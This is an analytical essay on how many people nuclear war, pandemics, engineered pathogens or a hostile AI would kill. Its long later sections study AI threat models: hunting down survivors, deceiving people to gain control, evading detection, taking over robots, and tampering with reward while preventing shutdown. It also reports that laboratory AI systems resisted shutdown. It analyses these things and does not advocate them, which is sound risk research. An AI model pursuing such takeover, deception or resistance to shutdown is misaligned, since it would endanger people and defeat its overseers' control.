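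Soot would reach even countries far from the explosions. In the simulations by Cheung and colleagues, the two hemispheres had comparable amounts after about two years. But the southern hemisphere has much more ocean, which cools slowly, and farming might hold up fairly well in some countries there. In the largest war Xia modeled, Australia is one of the few countries that can still feed itself, because it relies heavily on wheat and the model's spring wheat grows there about as well as before, or even better. New Zealand does worse than Australia but better than most countries. *Resilience to abrupt global catastrophic risks disrupting trade*, a study of food growing in a New Zealand city, assumes that crops there would yield between 39% and 92% of the normal amount, depending on the soot. New Zealand usually exports much of its food, so its people could survive on well under the normal harvest.

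Radiation seems unlikely to kill off people far from the fighting. In 2026, researchers at the University of Exeter modelled a war on the border between Ukraine and Russia with 100 weapons the size of the Hiroshima bomb. About 40% of the long-lived radioactive material eventually came down in the Southern Hemisphere (Piacente, 2026, *Un conflicto nuclear en la frontera entre Ucrania y Rusia*). But the highest total dose in distant countries was 0.9 millisieverts (Rambler, *Ученые оценили климатические последствия ядерной войны на границе РФ и Украины*), well below what people get from natural sources. A war with thousands of larger weapons would spread far more radioactive material.

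Soot also damages the ozone layer, which shields the ground from ultraviolet light. Xu, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Impacts of Nuclear War on Human Health from Changed Surface Ultraviolet Radiation*, cite simulations in which the ultraviolet index in the tropics passes 35 between six and ten years after the largest war. The World Health Organization calls anything above 11 extreme. Skin cancer would still add little to the death toll. Xu and colleagues estimate up to 75,000 extra deaths over a century after a small regional war. After the largest war, they estimate about 17,000 fewer deaths than normal, because the soot would at first block ultraviolet light too. The effect on crops and wild plants is a bigger unknown.

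Islands also depend on imports. Jehn cites research on how much island farming relies on foreign fuel and on how quickly New Zealand would run short of medicines if trade collapsed. Many refugees might arrive too. These problems could kill many islanders but seem very unlikely to kill them all. Samoa alone has about 200,000 people, 40 times the XPT's extinction threshold.

Refuges help much less against near-extinction than against extinction. Australia and New Zealand have a little over 30 million people between them, less than a tenth of the 400 million survivors needed to keep deaths below 95%. Roughly one person in ten lives south of the equator, so if nobody in the north survived, at least half of the people in the south would have to. Someone confident that island refuges would prevent extinction could still consistently give nuclear war a fairly high chance of killing 95% of humanity.

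### Why a pandemic would miss some people

A pandemic has to reach people one by one, and this makes the last few very hard to kill. Let *a* be the share of humanity that catches a disease and *f* the share of those infected who die. With 8.2 billion people in the world, the number left is:

survivors = 8.2 billion × (1 − *a* × *f*)

Near-extinction means the death of more than 95% of people, so a disease could cause it only by infecting more than 95% of people and killing more than 95% of those infected. If both shares were 99%, about 163 million people would survive. A disease that killed 99.99% of all people would leave about 820,000, still 164 times the XPT's extinction limit of 5,000 survivors. To get below that limit, a disease would have to spare fewer than one person in 1.6 million.

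Epidemics usually end before they reach everyone. As more people die or become immune after recovering, each new case has fewer people left to infect. Once the average case infects less than one other person, the outbreak shrinks. In the standard model, if each early case infects three others, about 6% of people never catch the disease. That is about 490 million people worldwide, so even if every infection were fatal, the toll would fall just short of a near-extinction. A more contagious disease would leave fewer survivors, but the model assumes that everyone mixes freely. In reality, people who see their neighbours dying stay away from each other, and survivors end up in scattered groups with little contact.

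In a pandemic, some people would be out of reach from the start, on remote islands, at polar stations or on ships at sea. Places that closed their borders early could also keep the disease out, unless someone had already brought it in. People also differ in their genes, general health and past infections, so a disease that kills almost everyone it infects will usually still spare a tiny fraction, which in a very large population is a lot of people.

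The historical record fits the expectation that a pandemic would leave survivors. ÓhÉigeartaigh notes that infectious disease contributed to only 3.7% of the known species extinctions between 1500 and 2008. The worst human example may be the diseases that European colonists brought to the Americas, which killed an estimated 90% of the indigenous population. If a pandemic killed the same share of the world's population today, 820 million people would survive, twice the near-extinction threshold.

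Even that toll may be more than a natural disease could cause now. Bridget Williams, who worked with the Forecasting Research Institute, reports that one XPT team pointed out that many of the worst epidemics struck populations with no previous exposure to a disease already common elsewhere. Few such populations remain in a connected world, so a comparable toll would need a disease new to everyone. The teams also expected vaccines, antibiotics and better surveillance to help, although air travel would make an outbreak spread faster.

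### Engineered pathogens and mirror bacteria

The historical record is much weaker evidence about diseases that people have deliberately made worse. Natural selection favours pathogens that spread, but it doesn't favour killing every host. A person who set out to cause as many deaths as possible would be limited only by their own skill and resources. The XPT's teams disagreed about how difficult it would be to make a pathogen lethal and contagious enough, and several forecasters thought making one would be easier than defending against it.

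Experts disagree widely about the risk of human extinction from a pandemic. ÓhÉigeartaigh cites Snyder-Beattie and Millett, who call the chance of full extinction from an engineered pathogen "extremely low", and the philosopher Toby Ord, who puts the risk at 1 in 30 over the next century. The two estimates may be closer than they look, because Williams lists Ord's figure as the risk of existential catastrophe, which includes a collapse from which humanity never recovers. In the XPT, seven specialists in biological risk gave a 1% chance of extinction from pathogens of any kind by 2100, over 80 times the superforecasters' figure. However, some of the XPT's experts were recruited for their interest in extinction, so they may be more worried than most people in their field.

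A lack of motive also limits the risk. Many forecasters doubted that a government would want a weapon it could not aim, though a few groups might. ÓhÉigeartaigh gives the example of Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult that tried to turn anthrax into a weapon and carried out attacks with nerve agents. But even Aum Shinrikyo planned to spare its several thousand members, so if it had killed everyone else, the number of survivors would have been close to the XPT's threshold for extinction.

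The most serious challenge to the expectation that a pandemic would leave survivors is a warning about mirror bacteria. Many biological molecules can exist in two mirror-image forms, like a left and a right hand, and all known organisms use the same forms. Mirror bacteria would be synthetic organisms built from the opposite ones. In December 2024, a group of leading biologists warned of a risk "of unprecedented scope and scale" and called for a halt to research aimed at creating such bacteria. According to ÓhÉigeartaigh, the group argued that they would probably resist the predators that keep ordinary bacteria in check and evade the immune systems of people, animals and plants.

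If the group is right, much of the reasoning in the previous section would not apply. An influenza outbreak dies down when it runs out of people to infect, but bacteria that could live in soil, water and other species would not need people, so someone who had avoided all human contact could still be exposed. Natural variation in immunity might also help less if the bacteria evaded immune defences that everyone shares. The loss of crops and livestock would threaten even those who escaped infection.

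The warning about mirror bacteria is a reason to give engineered biology a higher severity than ordinary pandemics, but it is hard to say how much higher. The threat is hypothetical, and nobody knows how well mirror bacteria would grow outside a laboratory. The forecasts in the 2022 tournament came before the warning. The right adjustment also depends on what share of engineered catastrophes mirror bacteria would cause. If they caused one in 20 and nearly always killed everyone, they would raise the severity of engineered catastrophes as a whole from the 1.3% implied by the superforecasters' medians to about 6%.

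### Deaths from collapse

In a nuclear war or a pandemic, a later wave of deaths might be larger than the first, because modern societies depend on long supply chains with little in reserve. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Cascading Disasters, Systemic Risks, and Nuclear War* argues that even a limited nuclear exchange could set off failures in food, water, power and finance far from any explosion, when governments were least able to cope.

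Farming is especially exposed. Jehn cites an estimate that the loss of fertiliser, pesticides and other supplies could cut production by up to 70%. Some of that loss would add to the losses from the cold. The world stores only about nine months' worth of food. Another study found that deeper ground frost would probably disrupt drinking water across large parts of the Northern Hemisphere. A severe pandemic could have similar effects without damaging buildings. ÓhÉigeartaigh describes a scenario by Gopal and colleagues in which disease disrupts food, water, power and policing until civilisation collapses.

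In the lecture abstract, Toon goes further than the famine models and suggests that environmental damage and the breakdown of society could together kill ten times as many people as the explosions, a toll "approaching the population of the planet". Toon compares this with the asteroid impact 66 million years ago, which caused physically similar but more extreme changes and wiped out about 75% of known species.

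These arguments are a stronger reason to think a catastrophe could kill 95% of people than to think it could cause extinction. Suppose the largest nuclear war left a billion people alive after two years, and the loss of fertiliser, clean water and medicine then killed 70% of them, leaving 300 million. No single step is far-fetched, but the outcome requires a very large war, a severe nuclear winter and little international help. The 5% median for nuclear war on Metaculus is defensible only if this combination is rare among wars that kill a tenth of humanity. Extinction would require the collapse to continue until almost every isolated community had also failed.

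The deaths also have to come soon enough to count. Metaculus allows 25 years for the population decline to reach 95%, long enough to include most of a famine and its aftermath. The main nuclear winter simulations run for only 15 to 20 years, so the later part of that period is largely unexplored.

### Whether the survivors could rebuild

Humans lived without trade, hospitals or electricity for nearly all of their history, and for most of it without farms. ÓhÉigeartaigh cites work by Snyder-Beattie and colleagues, who used the long survival of the genus *Homo* to estimate that the risk of extinction from natural causes is below 1 in 870,000 per year. Our ancestors got through ice ages and huge volcanic eruptions with simple tools and small populations. Losing modern technology would kill a great many people who depend on it, but a few thousand could still survive.

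ÓhÉigeartaigh also reports that Seth Baum, who studies catastrophic risks, cautions that this record leaves out how natural threats would interact with the weaknesses of modern civilisation. Most people today cannot hunt, farm without machinery or make their own tools. Survivors might also face a damaged climate and the loss of many wild species. But they would have advantages that no earlier humans had, including books, scrap metal, domesticated plants and the knowledge that germs cause disease. Communities that still live mainly by fishing, herding or small-scale farming would have the least to relearn.

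The number of survivors would matter less once a group was large enough to avoid inbreeding and had enough food. If 820,000 survivors grew by 1% a year, there would be 8.2 billion people again after about 925 years. At 0.1% a year, closer to the pace before modern medicine, it would take more than 9,000 years, which is still short compared with the age of the species. A few thousand people would be much more vulnerable, especially in scattered groups that could not reach each other, because one bad winter or local outbreak might kill everyone in a group.

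ÓhÉigeartaigh's review notes that some scholars think a few human populations would survive even an asteroid impact like the one 66 million years ago. ÓhÉigeartaigh thinks extinction through disease is most plausible in combination with other disasters. For example, a war might leave the survivors unable to contain a later pandemic.

If a catastrophe kills 95% of people within the time limit, it counts as a near-extinction and the forecast question resolves positively, even if the survivors' descendants later repopulate the world. Research on rebuilding is therefore evidence about extinction and humanity's long-term future, but it can't justify the 5% median for nuclear war on Metaculus. That figure has to be justified by the size of the war, the amount of soot and how well people would share food.

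### No pursuit of the survivors

After a nuclear war, the danger to survivors would fade. Soot falls out of the atmosphere over several years, fallout becomes less radioactive, and armies that have lost their cities and fuel have little ability or reason to attack a distant fishing village. An ordinary pandemic also slows as it runs out of people to infect. Soot, fallout and pathogens can't identify who is still alive, work out why they survived and try again to kill them. Human attackers could do that for a while, but the catastrophe would also deprive them of the food, health and working equipment they need.

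## Whether an AI could reach the people other hazards miss

People on remote islands would survive a nuclear war or a pandemic partly because nothing would be looking for them. A sufficiently capable AI could look. Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament*, a blog post about the XPT, guesses that participants gave AI the highest chance of causing extinction because it "can deliberately hunt down survivors". The argument behind that guess has four premises and a conclusion:

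1. A capable AI can plan an attack and choose its methods for their effect on people.
2. It can combine methods, so that one kills the people another would miss.
3. It can see how survivors protect themselves and change its approach.
4. It is still there after the first attack, so survivors who rebuild are no safer than before.
5. Therefore, the gaps that save people from other hazards would close.

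The premises concern what a future AI could do. They leave aside whether it would have any reason to do it.

### Planning and combining methods

Disease is the clearest example of the difference planning could make. The biologist Roger Brent and two co-authors from RAND, a research organisation, called the coronavirus "an unthinking adversary". They warned that thinking adversaries could design much deadlier pathogens, as Genetic Literacy Project's *The threat of biological conflict is rising. Are we prepared?* (2024) reports. In their worst case, the death toll might exceed that of the Black Death, which killed a third of Europeans. That could still be far short of 95%, so the ability to plan isn't enough to show that an AI catastrophe would kill nearly everyone.

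An AI would also have to be able to carry out its plan. *International AI Safety Report 2026*, published in February, found that AI agents reliably failed on longer tasks, lost track of their progress and often could not adapt to unexpected obstacles. But the length of task they could handle had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Cold Takes' *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* argues that even AI systems of roughly human ability could come to outnumber people and control more resources, which would give them the advantage if they coordinated. On current trends, the ability to plan looks like the easiest part of the argument to accept.

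Adding a second method of killing might add very little to the death toll, because the people one method misses are often the people another would miss too. Someone on a remote island, for example, escapes both a pathogen and a bombing for the same reason. If each method instead killed 99% of people and missed the rest at random, one method would leave 82 million people alive, two would leave 820,000, three would leave 8,200 and four would leave 82.

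A planner could get round this by aiming the second method at whoever survived the first. RAND's 2025 study of extinction, quoted in The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025), gives the example of a pathogen that might not have to kill more than 99% of people if nuclear strikes also hit the surviving population centres. That could work against cities and towns, but not against scattered villages, because they far outnumber the world's nuclear warheads.

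### Adapting to defences and outlasting survivors

Repeated attacks are much harder to survive than a single one. Suppose 1,000 isolated communities remain, and each attack has a 90% chance of destroying any community still standing. On average, 100 would survive the first attack, 10 the second and 1 the third. After the fifth, there would be only about a 1% chance that any community was left. But this assumes that the last communities are as easy to find as the first. If the attacker's success rate fell from 90% to 10% after the second attack, about seven communities would remain after the fifth.

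People would also fight back. One XPT team pointed out that an AI trying to take over mines, chip supplies and robot factories would have to get past the armed forces of the United States, Russia, China, India, Israel and Pakistan, any or all of which might try to destroy it. Defenders would presumably have AI systems too. Another team noted that AI might speed up the design of vaccines as well as pathogens, although making enough doses would take time.

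A hostile AI that had spread around the world would be hard to target. Vermeer (2025), in *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, considered three emergency responses to such an AI: disabling electronics with a nuclear explosion high in the atmosphere, shutting down the internet, and deploying a specialised AI against it. The first two would also cut off power or communications that people need. RAND's *Infinite Potential* describes an exercise in which participants played senior US officials during a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents. One of their main needs was to work out who was attacking. An AI that could hide its role might set countries against each other before any of them knew an AI was responsible.

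If a hostile AI survived the first attack, the human survivors would no longer become safer with time, because the AI could interrupt their recovery at any point. It would have the most reason to do so when they began to regain their technology. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) lists persistence among the factors that determine how severe an AI catastrophe would be, along with the AI's access to outside systems and humanity's remaining capacity to recover.

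An AI might not be able to keep running, because software needs working computers. In early 2026, AI systems had resisted being shut down only in certain laboratory settings, and they could not reliably copy themselves to new hardware. One obstacle, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, was the identity checks for renting cloud computers. These look like practical barriers that a more capable system might overcome. Even then, people might eventually regain control. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) distinguishes cases in which regaining control would be extremely costly from those in which it would be impossible. If people regained control after a fifth of humanity had died, the result would be a global catastrophe with billions of survivors. An AI's persistence is a reason to expect that a catastrophe that had killed a tenth of humanity would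 go on to kill nearly everyone only if such an AI would usually be impossible to stop or take many years to stop.

### RAND's search for a route to extinction

The most detailed attempt to test whether an AI could kill everyone is RAND's *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2025), by Michael Vermeer, Lathrop and Moon. They hypothesized that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat, because they expected humans to be too adaptable, numerous and widely spread. Vermeer writes in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* that the team counted only the death of every human as extinction and did not ask whether an AI would try to cause it. They examined nuclear weapons, pathogens and geoengineering (deliberately changing the climate).

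#### Nuclear weapons

The team found no plausible way for an AI to cause extinction with nuclear weapons. A government might build AI into its chain of command, or an AI might deceive the people who control the weapons or break into the systems. But Vermeer writes that even if an AI launched all of the world's more than 12,000 warheads, some people would most likely survive the explosions, fallout and nuclear winter. The fires would produce less ash than the asteroid that wiped out the dinosaurs, and there are too few warheads to irradiate all the world's farmland.

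An AI might not get that far. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, told CNN that nuclear facilities have no connection to the public internet, according to a report carried by Scripps News. Stuxnet, a computer worm that damaged Iran's nuclear facilities, had to get in on a USB drive. This is evidence that the barrier helps, but it also shows that a person can carry malware across it.

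#### Pathogens

The team could not determine whether pathogens are a likely extinction threat, and did not rule it out. They thought someone could probably design a combination of pathogens that would kill nearly everyone infected, and that an AI could spread them quickly around the world. However, some communities would isolate themselves when they saw what was happening. The AI would have to reach them or kill them some other way, which would require human helpers or robots that could do many kinds of work. Meanwhile, the infrastructure the AI ran on would almost certainly shut down as the people maintaining it died.

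#### Geoengineering

Geoengineering was the only route the team called "a true extinction threat". Some industrial gases trap far more heat than carbon dioxide and stay in the atmosphere for hundreds or thousands of years. According to Vermeer, a few hundred million tonnes of these gases, less than the weight of plastic the world makes each year, would leave nowhere on Earth fit to live in. Ordinary climate change would not be an extinction threat, even if AI accelerated it, because people could move towards the poles.

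This method would make the whole planet too hot to survive, so an AI would not have to find people to kill them. However, it would need to organise production on an enormous scale while hiding the purpose and evading international monitoring. The team said it was unclear how AI would help to do this.

#### The four capabilities

From these scenarios, the team identified four things an AI would need to cause extinction:

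- the objective of causing human extinction
- control over key physical systems, such as weapons or chemical plants
- the ability to persuade or deceive people into helping, and to avoid detection
- the ability to keep running without people to maintain it

The team concluded that an AI lacking any one of these would fail. Vermeer still considers it plausible that someone could build an AI with all four, perhaps unintentionally.

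The study is weaker evidence against extinction than its sceptical tone suggests. It says that geoengineering might falsify its hypothesis, and it leaves the question about pathogens open. It also warns that a small surviving population would be much more vulnerable to the next disaster, so an AI might not have to kill the last survivors itself.

Some of the obstacles also matter much less for near-extinction. An AI would have to reach every isolated community to cause extinction, but it could ignore all of them and still kill 95% of humanity. Someone could therefore accept everything in RAND's study and still think that an AI catastrophe would probably reduce the population to below 400 million.

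RAND's claim that extinction could not happen by accident applies only to the three routes RAND examined. One XPT team imagined an AI that removes oxygen from the atmosphere to stop metal corroding, indifferent to the living things that breathe it. The example is far-fetched, but the AI would not have to intend to kill anyone. Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, told CNN that AI systems that simply wanted to run more computers might transform the world until people could no longer survive in it. Such an AI would need enormous industrial power, but it would not have to hunt people down.

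### Taking control first

The Existential Risk Observatory thinks RAND tested the wrong thing. Its reply, *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction*, points out that conquerors seldom kill everyone in the territory they want. The Netherlands surrendered in 1940 after German bombing killed 1,150 people in Rotterdam, about one in 8,000 of the country's 9 million inhabitants. An AI could similarly show overwhelming strength and weaken its opponents' ability to resist. Once in control, it could cause extinction by any method and over any length of time.

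This exposes a gap in RAND's study. A community that isolates itself can outlast a pathogen, but it could not outlast an AI that held power and had no deadline. Control would also make killing easier, because the AI could order some people to kill others or to make weapons under a false pretext. The Observatory also objects that RAND gives no reason why a future AI would limit itself to three methods that people have already thought of.

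One reader replied that bringing in loss of control "moves the goalpost", since RAND had chosen to study techniques that could cause extinction. That is a fair defence of the study's scope, but it does not justify using the study to estimate the overall risk of extinction from AI, which also depends on what could happen after a takeover.

The comparison with Rotterdam does not explain how an AI would gain control. The Dutch surrendered to an army that was already in their country and had the soldiers to occupy it. Other countries kept fighting, and Germany lost the Netherlands five years later. An AI would have to take control of the whole world and keep it. The Observatory suggests that it could manipulate people through the media and hire them with stolen money, but admits that this scenario is speculative and that calculations would do little to prove or disprove it.

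At the death rate in the Rotterdam example, an AI takeover of the whole world would kill about a million people. A global catastrophe requires about 800 times as many deaths, so the takeover alone would not count as one. It would count only if the AI went on to kill a tenth of humanity within five years, and by then nobody could stop it from killing the rest. The Observatory's argument therefore supports a high conditional severity more than a high chance of catastrophe. An extermination over several centuries would not count in either figure.

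### The cost of finding everyone

Many XPT forecasters doubted that an AI would bother to find the last survivors. Rose Hadshar's summary of the teams' arguments about AI, written with the Forecasting Research Institute, quotes one team's estimates that 2 million people live in the Sahara and that about 10,000 belong to uncontacted tribes, which do not rely on the outside world. Another team argued that an AI would have no more reason to exterminate tribal people in Papua New Guinea than to exterminate the world's raccoons, because neither would threaten it. A third thought that even an AI with the goal of turning everything into paperclips, a standard thought experiment, would be unlikely to search every jungle village for raw material.

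One team said that a single isolated tribe would be enough for humanity to survive. That may be enough to prevent literal extinction, but all the uncontacted tribes together would number only about twice the XPT's threshold of 5,000. The 2 million people in the Sahara are far above that threshold.

These arguments are strongest against an AI that kills people because they might interfere with it. They are weaker against one that makes the planet uninhabitable, because that takes the same effort however many people are hiding. A search that would be an enormous effort for an AI with a few thousand robots might also be a minor one for an AI that controlled most of the world's factories. And as with the isolated communities in RAND's study, the survival of people in remote places would not prevent near-extinction.

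Forecasters who were more worried pointed to the many ways an AI could cause a catastrophe, including biological and nuclear weapons, attacks on supply chains and tiny self-replicating machines. One team thought an AI might develop technologies that nobody has yet imagined. Some also argued that a single careless developer could create a dangerous AI, so people would have to avoid the mistake every time.

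Having many routes to extinction raises the risk only if they don't all fail for the same reason. If an AI had ten independent routes, each with a 1% chance of success, there would be an almost 10% chance that at least one would succeed. But most of the routes share obstacles. An AI that could not reach isolated communities, or could not maintain its own computers, might fail on all ten. The total chance could then be much closer to 1%.

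Technologies that nobody has thought of are harder to assess. Soares thinks the details of how an AI would kill everyone don't matter, because a superintelligence would find methods humans can't imagine. Khlaaf objects that scientific claims have to be falsifiable, and no test could rule out an unknown method. History partly supports Soares. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) notes that the destructive power of the world's explosives grew ten-thousandfold between 1925 and the 1980s, because of nuclear weapons. A military planner in 1925 who considered only existing explosives would have badly underestimated future weapons. But RAND does not think even nuclear weapons could kill everyone. The possibility of unknown methods is a good reason not to treat the risk as zero, but it can't justify a particular high estimate.

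### How hard the laboratory step would be

An AI that wanted to use an engineered disease would need someone or something to make it. In the CNN report from September 2026, Thomas Larsen of the AI Futures Project said it was easy to imagine a much smarter and more strategic AI tricking a person into building a virus and releasing it. He pointed out that people already talk to AI systems about which experiments to run. Soares suggested in the same report that an AI might not need a person if it could use an automated laboratory.

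Eric Xing, a professor of machine learning at Carnegie Mellon University with doctorates in microbiology and computer science, compared the task to building with Lego without instructions. Every part has to go in at the right time and under the right conditions, or the whole thing fails. Xing argued that if this were easy, drug design would be easy too. Xing also pointed out that blueprints for chemical weapons are openly available online, but the weapons are not widespread because laws and supply controls work well.

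Xing's example of chemical weapons shows that a design is not enough without the materials. This is less reassuring in the situation Larsen describes, where the person doing the work might already have a laboratory, a good reason to order supplies and no idea of the real purpose. The work would still be difficult, so most attempts would probably fail, and each would give someone a chance to notice. A more capable AI might need fewer attempts, but nobody knows how far it could replace experiments with predictions.

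In 2022, one XPT team took a view close to Xing's. It argued that creating a novel pathogen would require a lot of laboratory work and new knowledge, which intelligence alone does not provide. It doubted that any actor, however intelligent, could kill even 10% of humanity this way, especially without the cooperation of the people under attack.

Even if Larsen is right about the laboratory, the resulting pandemic would be severe but might leave many survivors. If Xing is right, some attacks would fail completely, and others might produce a pathogen that kills far fewer people than intended. Only the partial successes that still killed a tenth of humanity would lower conditional severity.

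### An AI that needs people to keep it running

AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, says that killing all humans would be "suicide" for an AI in a society like today's, because people run the power plants that supply its electricity. RAND's requirement that an AI be able to survive without human maintainers reflects the same dependence on people.

In her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, Ajeya Cotra of the AI evaluation group METR calls AI systems "self-sufficient" if they could keep making more copies of themselves indefinitely after every human suddenly died. Such systems would have to repair their power supply, mine raw materials, make chips and build the robots that did all this work.

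No major industry is close to that point. If people stopped all farm work, for example, output would fall to zero, however many tractors there were. Cotra uses "adequacy" for the stage when machines could produce at least something on their own, and "parity" for the stage when removing the machines would reduce output more than removing the people would (Planned Obsolescence). An AI that had only just reached adequacy in making chips and electricity might survive the deaths of all humans, but its production would collapse, so it would have a strong reason to wait.

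People disagree about how long an AI would have to wait before it no longer needed humans. In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, a 2026 conversation between Cotra and Timothy B. Lee, Cotra thinks self-sufficient AI is more likely than not within ten years. Lee, a journalist who writes about AI and robotics, gives it less than a 10% chance within 20 years. His median estimate is 50 years, and he thinks there is a 10% to 20% chance that it will never happen.

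#### How many people it would need

An AI's dependence on people protects much better against extinction than against near-extinction. Cotra guesses that keeping today's AI systems running takes tens of millions of people. A catastrophe that killed 95% of humanity could leave 400 million, several times as many. An AI could not kill people at random, because it would need the right specialists in the right places, along with the people who fed and supplied them. But an AI in control might be able to choose who survived, and needing tens of millions of workers would not force it to spare billions.

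The number of people an AI needs could also fall. Cotra thinks an AI civilisation might one day need millions of robots but only thousands of people, coerced or willing, whom it could direct through cameras and earpieces. Lee disagrees because the work that needs people is spread all over the world. A machine might do 99% of the work at a mine in Chile, but someone would have to be there to do the last 1%.

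An AI might not need to replace every human worker before attacking. Chips can run for years, and a power grid with few customers left would have electricity to spare. An AI with some robots and enough working solar panels might have time to build the rest of what it needed. But it would be taking a great risk, because a few failures it could not repair might destroy it too.

An AI's dependence on people may only postpone the danger. Cotra considers it plausible that AI systems could take over the world and keep control while they still needed people for important physical work. Those people would be safe only until machines could replace them. *Reframing AGI Confrontation with Off Earth Autonomy* (2026) describes dependence on human-controlled resources as "neither binary nor permanent". It suggests that an AI could gradually build its own industry in space, where machines can work without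 air or food, while still trading with Earth. This would take several decades to a century by the paper's estimate, which would put most of the danger close to or beyond the forecasts' deadline of 2100.

A survey after the XPT asked forecasters to assume that, by 2070, cheap AI would be able to replace human labour fully or would transform the world to a similar degree. Under that assumption, the superforecasters' median chance of human extinction by 2100 was 1%, compared with 0.225% for extinction caused by AI without the assumption. For the AI experts, it was 6%, compared with 2%. Both groups were thus more worried when AI no longer needed human workers, but most of the superforecasters' doubts about extinction must have had causes other than AI's dependence on people. For extinction by 2200, the superforecasters' median tripled to 3%, while the experts' rose only to 7%.

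### What better robots change

Robots are the most obvious way for AI to stop depending on people. Cotra says factories already produce thousands or tens of thousands of humanoid robots, and she thinks the robots' main weakness is software. If so, progress in AI could make existing robots much more useful. She points to a 2025 advance by Google DeepMind that included videos of robots coping with small changes in their surroundings.

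Lee thinks robot bodies are a serious problem too. A human hand is full of touch sensors and can pick up a fragile object without crushing it. A human body can also work for decades and heal its own cuts, while a robot whose elbow motor wears out after a week has to go back to the factory. Lee thinks it would take 10 to 20 years to get from a prototype with all the necessary human abilities to between 100 million and a billion affordable, repairable robots. CNN reported in September 2026 that Elon Musk's Optimus robots had repeatedly missed their announced schedule.

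Even with rapid growth, building 100 million robots would take years. If factories made 10,000 in the first year and doubled production every year, the total would pass 100 million in the 14th year, or in the tenth if production tripled every year. Both calculations ignore robots that wear out. An AI might need fewer than 100 million, or it might develop microscopic machines based on biology and not need humanoid robots at all. Cotra takes that possibility seriously, while Lee thinks it might require decades of new research.

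Robots would also need practical knowledge. Lee thinks that if everyone in the semiconductor industry disappeared but left the machines and textbooks behind, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories, because workers know a great deal about particular machines that nobody has written down. Cotra replies that companies would profit from training AI on this knowledge, and that a sufficiently capable AI could work out the rest by trial and error.

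Robots could make an attack easier long before they could run a chip factory. In *Averting a Robot Catastrophe*, Vermeer, Bonds and colleagues (2025) warn that a software update could put millions of robots, including self-driving cars and drones, under a hostile AI's control. They are most concerned about robots that move easily, handle objects skilfully and run AI on board. Such robots could supply some of the physical control that RAND's earlier study found an AI would need, and could reach people without human accomplices, though delivery drones and self-driving cars cannot repair a power station.

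The progress in robotics by late 2026 therefore makes it more believable that AI could eventually do without people, which would raise conditional severity for later decades. For the next few years, however, it does more to help an AI attack people than to help it survive their deaths. An AI that attacked during that period might kill a great many people and then fail along with the power grid, or have to stop killing because it still needed the survivors.

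## Whether an AI that had taken power would kill people

Being able to kill nearly everyone would not give an AI a reason to do it. Ryan Greenblatt's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (2025) is the most detailed attempt to estimate how often a takeover would end in mass death. Greenblatt, who works at the AI safety group Redwood Research, guesses that a takeover would kill about half of all people on average and cause extinction about a quarter of the time. Nate Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute expect a takeover to kill everyone. Greenblatt and the other two disagree mainly about whether a powerful AI would care about people even slightly.

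### Why an AI might kill

The most obvious reason for an AI to kill people is to take or keep power. People could sabotage an AI that was only a little stronger than they were, or build another AI to oppose it, so killing much of the population might improve its chances. Failed takeover attempts could also kill many people before one succeeded. An AI whose goal had nothing to do with power might also have a reason to strike first. In Hadshar's summary of the XPT, one team's AI expert argues that it would often be easier for an AI to tamper with the source of its reward than to earn the reward properly. People who noticed would want to reprogram the AI or shut it down, and it would want to stop them.

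An AI that had taken power could kill people as a side effect. If it wanted more computers, energy or spacecraft, it would probably expand industry very fast. Greenblatt thinks this expansion would kill everyone unless the AI had a motive to prevent that, because it might boil the oceans or strip the Earth of living things for energy and materials. One XPT team suggested that an AI might instead cool the planet, since computers run better at lower temperatures. Another thought rival AIs might wipe out humanity while fighting each other.

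An AI might also want people dead, or want to do something to them that amounts to death. Humans feature heavily in its training, so it might end up with odd preferences about them. Greenblatt considers this unlikely, because an AI that reflected on its goals would probably settle on ones less specific than what happens to the people now alive.

Some XPT forecasters doubted that an AI would have any of these motives. One team thought AIs would be more likely to control people than to destroy them, because people could be a useful resource. It also asked why AIs would confine themselves to the Earth when space has far more resources, though an AI could use resources from both.

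### The case that nearly everyone would die

Soares's *But why would the AI kill us?* considers an AI that is completely indifferent to people. Such an AI would burn the world's forests as well as mine asteroids, as long as living things yielded more energy than it took to collect them. Soares roughly recalls that burning a square metre of the biosphere yields about ten times as much energy as a day's sunlight on the same area. An AI trying to spread through space could use this energy to start faster and reach galaxies that the expansion of the universe would otherwise carry out of range. It might also enclose the sun to capture all its light, which would freeze the Earth.

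Soares also argues that an AI might kill people for its own security. People who had built one superintelligence might build a second, which could be a real threat to the first, and killing everyone would probably be easier than watching everyone forever. This argument is more convincing for an AI that has only just won than for one that is far ahead. One commenter replied that assigning several superintelligent guards to each person would take few resources compared with feeding that person.

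Yudkowsky and Soares make the wider case in their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. According to AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025), they argue that developers grow AI systems through training and can't choose what the systems end up wanting. They compare this to evolution, which gave people a taste for sugar because it led them to energy-rich food. People then invented sucralose, which tastes sweet but contains no energy. Training that rewards an AI for pleasing people might likewise leave it wanting something that has little to do with their welfare. Such an AI might treat people as we treat orangutans, whose forests we destroy for the land even though most of us would like them to thrive.

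Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that being useful to an AI with strange goals would keep anyone alive for long. In *Humans Are Almost Never the Most Efficient Solution*, part of the book's online supplement, they imagine an AI that loves symmetry. People are roughly symmetrical and make symmetrical things, such as car wheels, but the AI could rearrange the same atoms into something more symmetrical. Even if it had to use humans, it could clone the most symmetrical ones and store them using few resources, much as factory farms do with hens. They make the same argument about an AI that values truth, which the company xAI has proposed building as a way to keep people safe.

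Soares points out that the number of horses fell sharply after the car was invented, and that the remaining horses survive because some people enjoy having them around. On this view, people would survive only if an AI cared about them for their own sake. Soares thinks making an AI care even a tiny bit is almost as hard as solving the whole alignment problem.

### What it would cost to spare humanity

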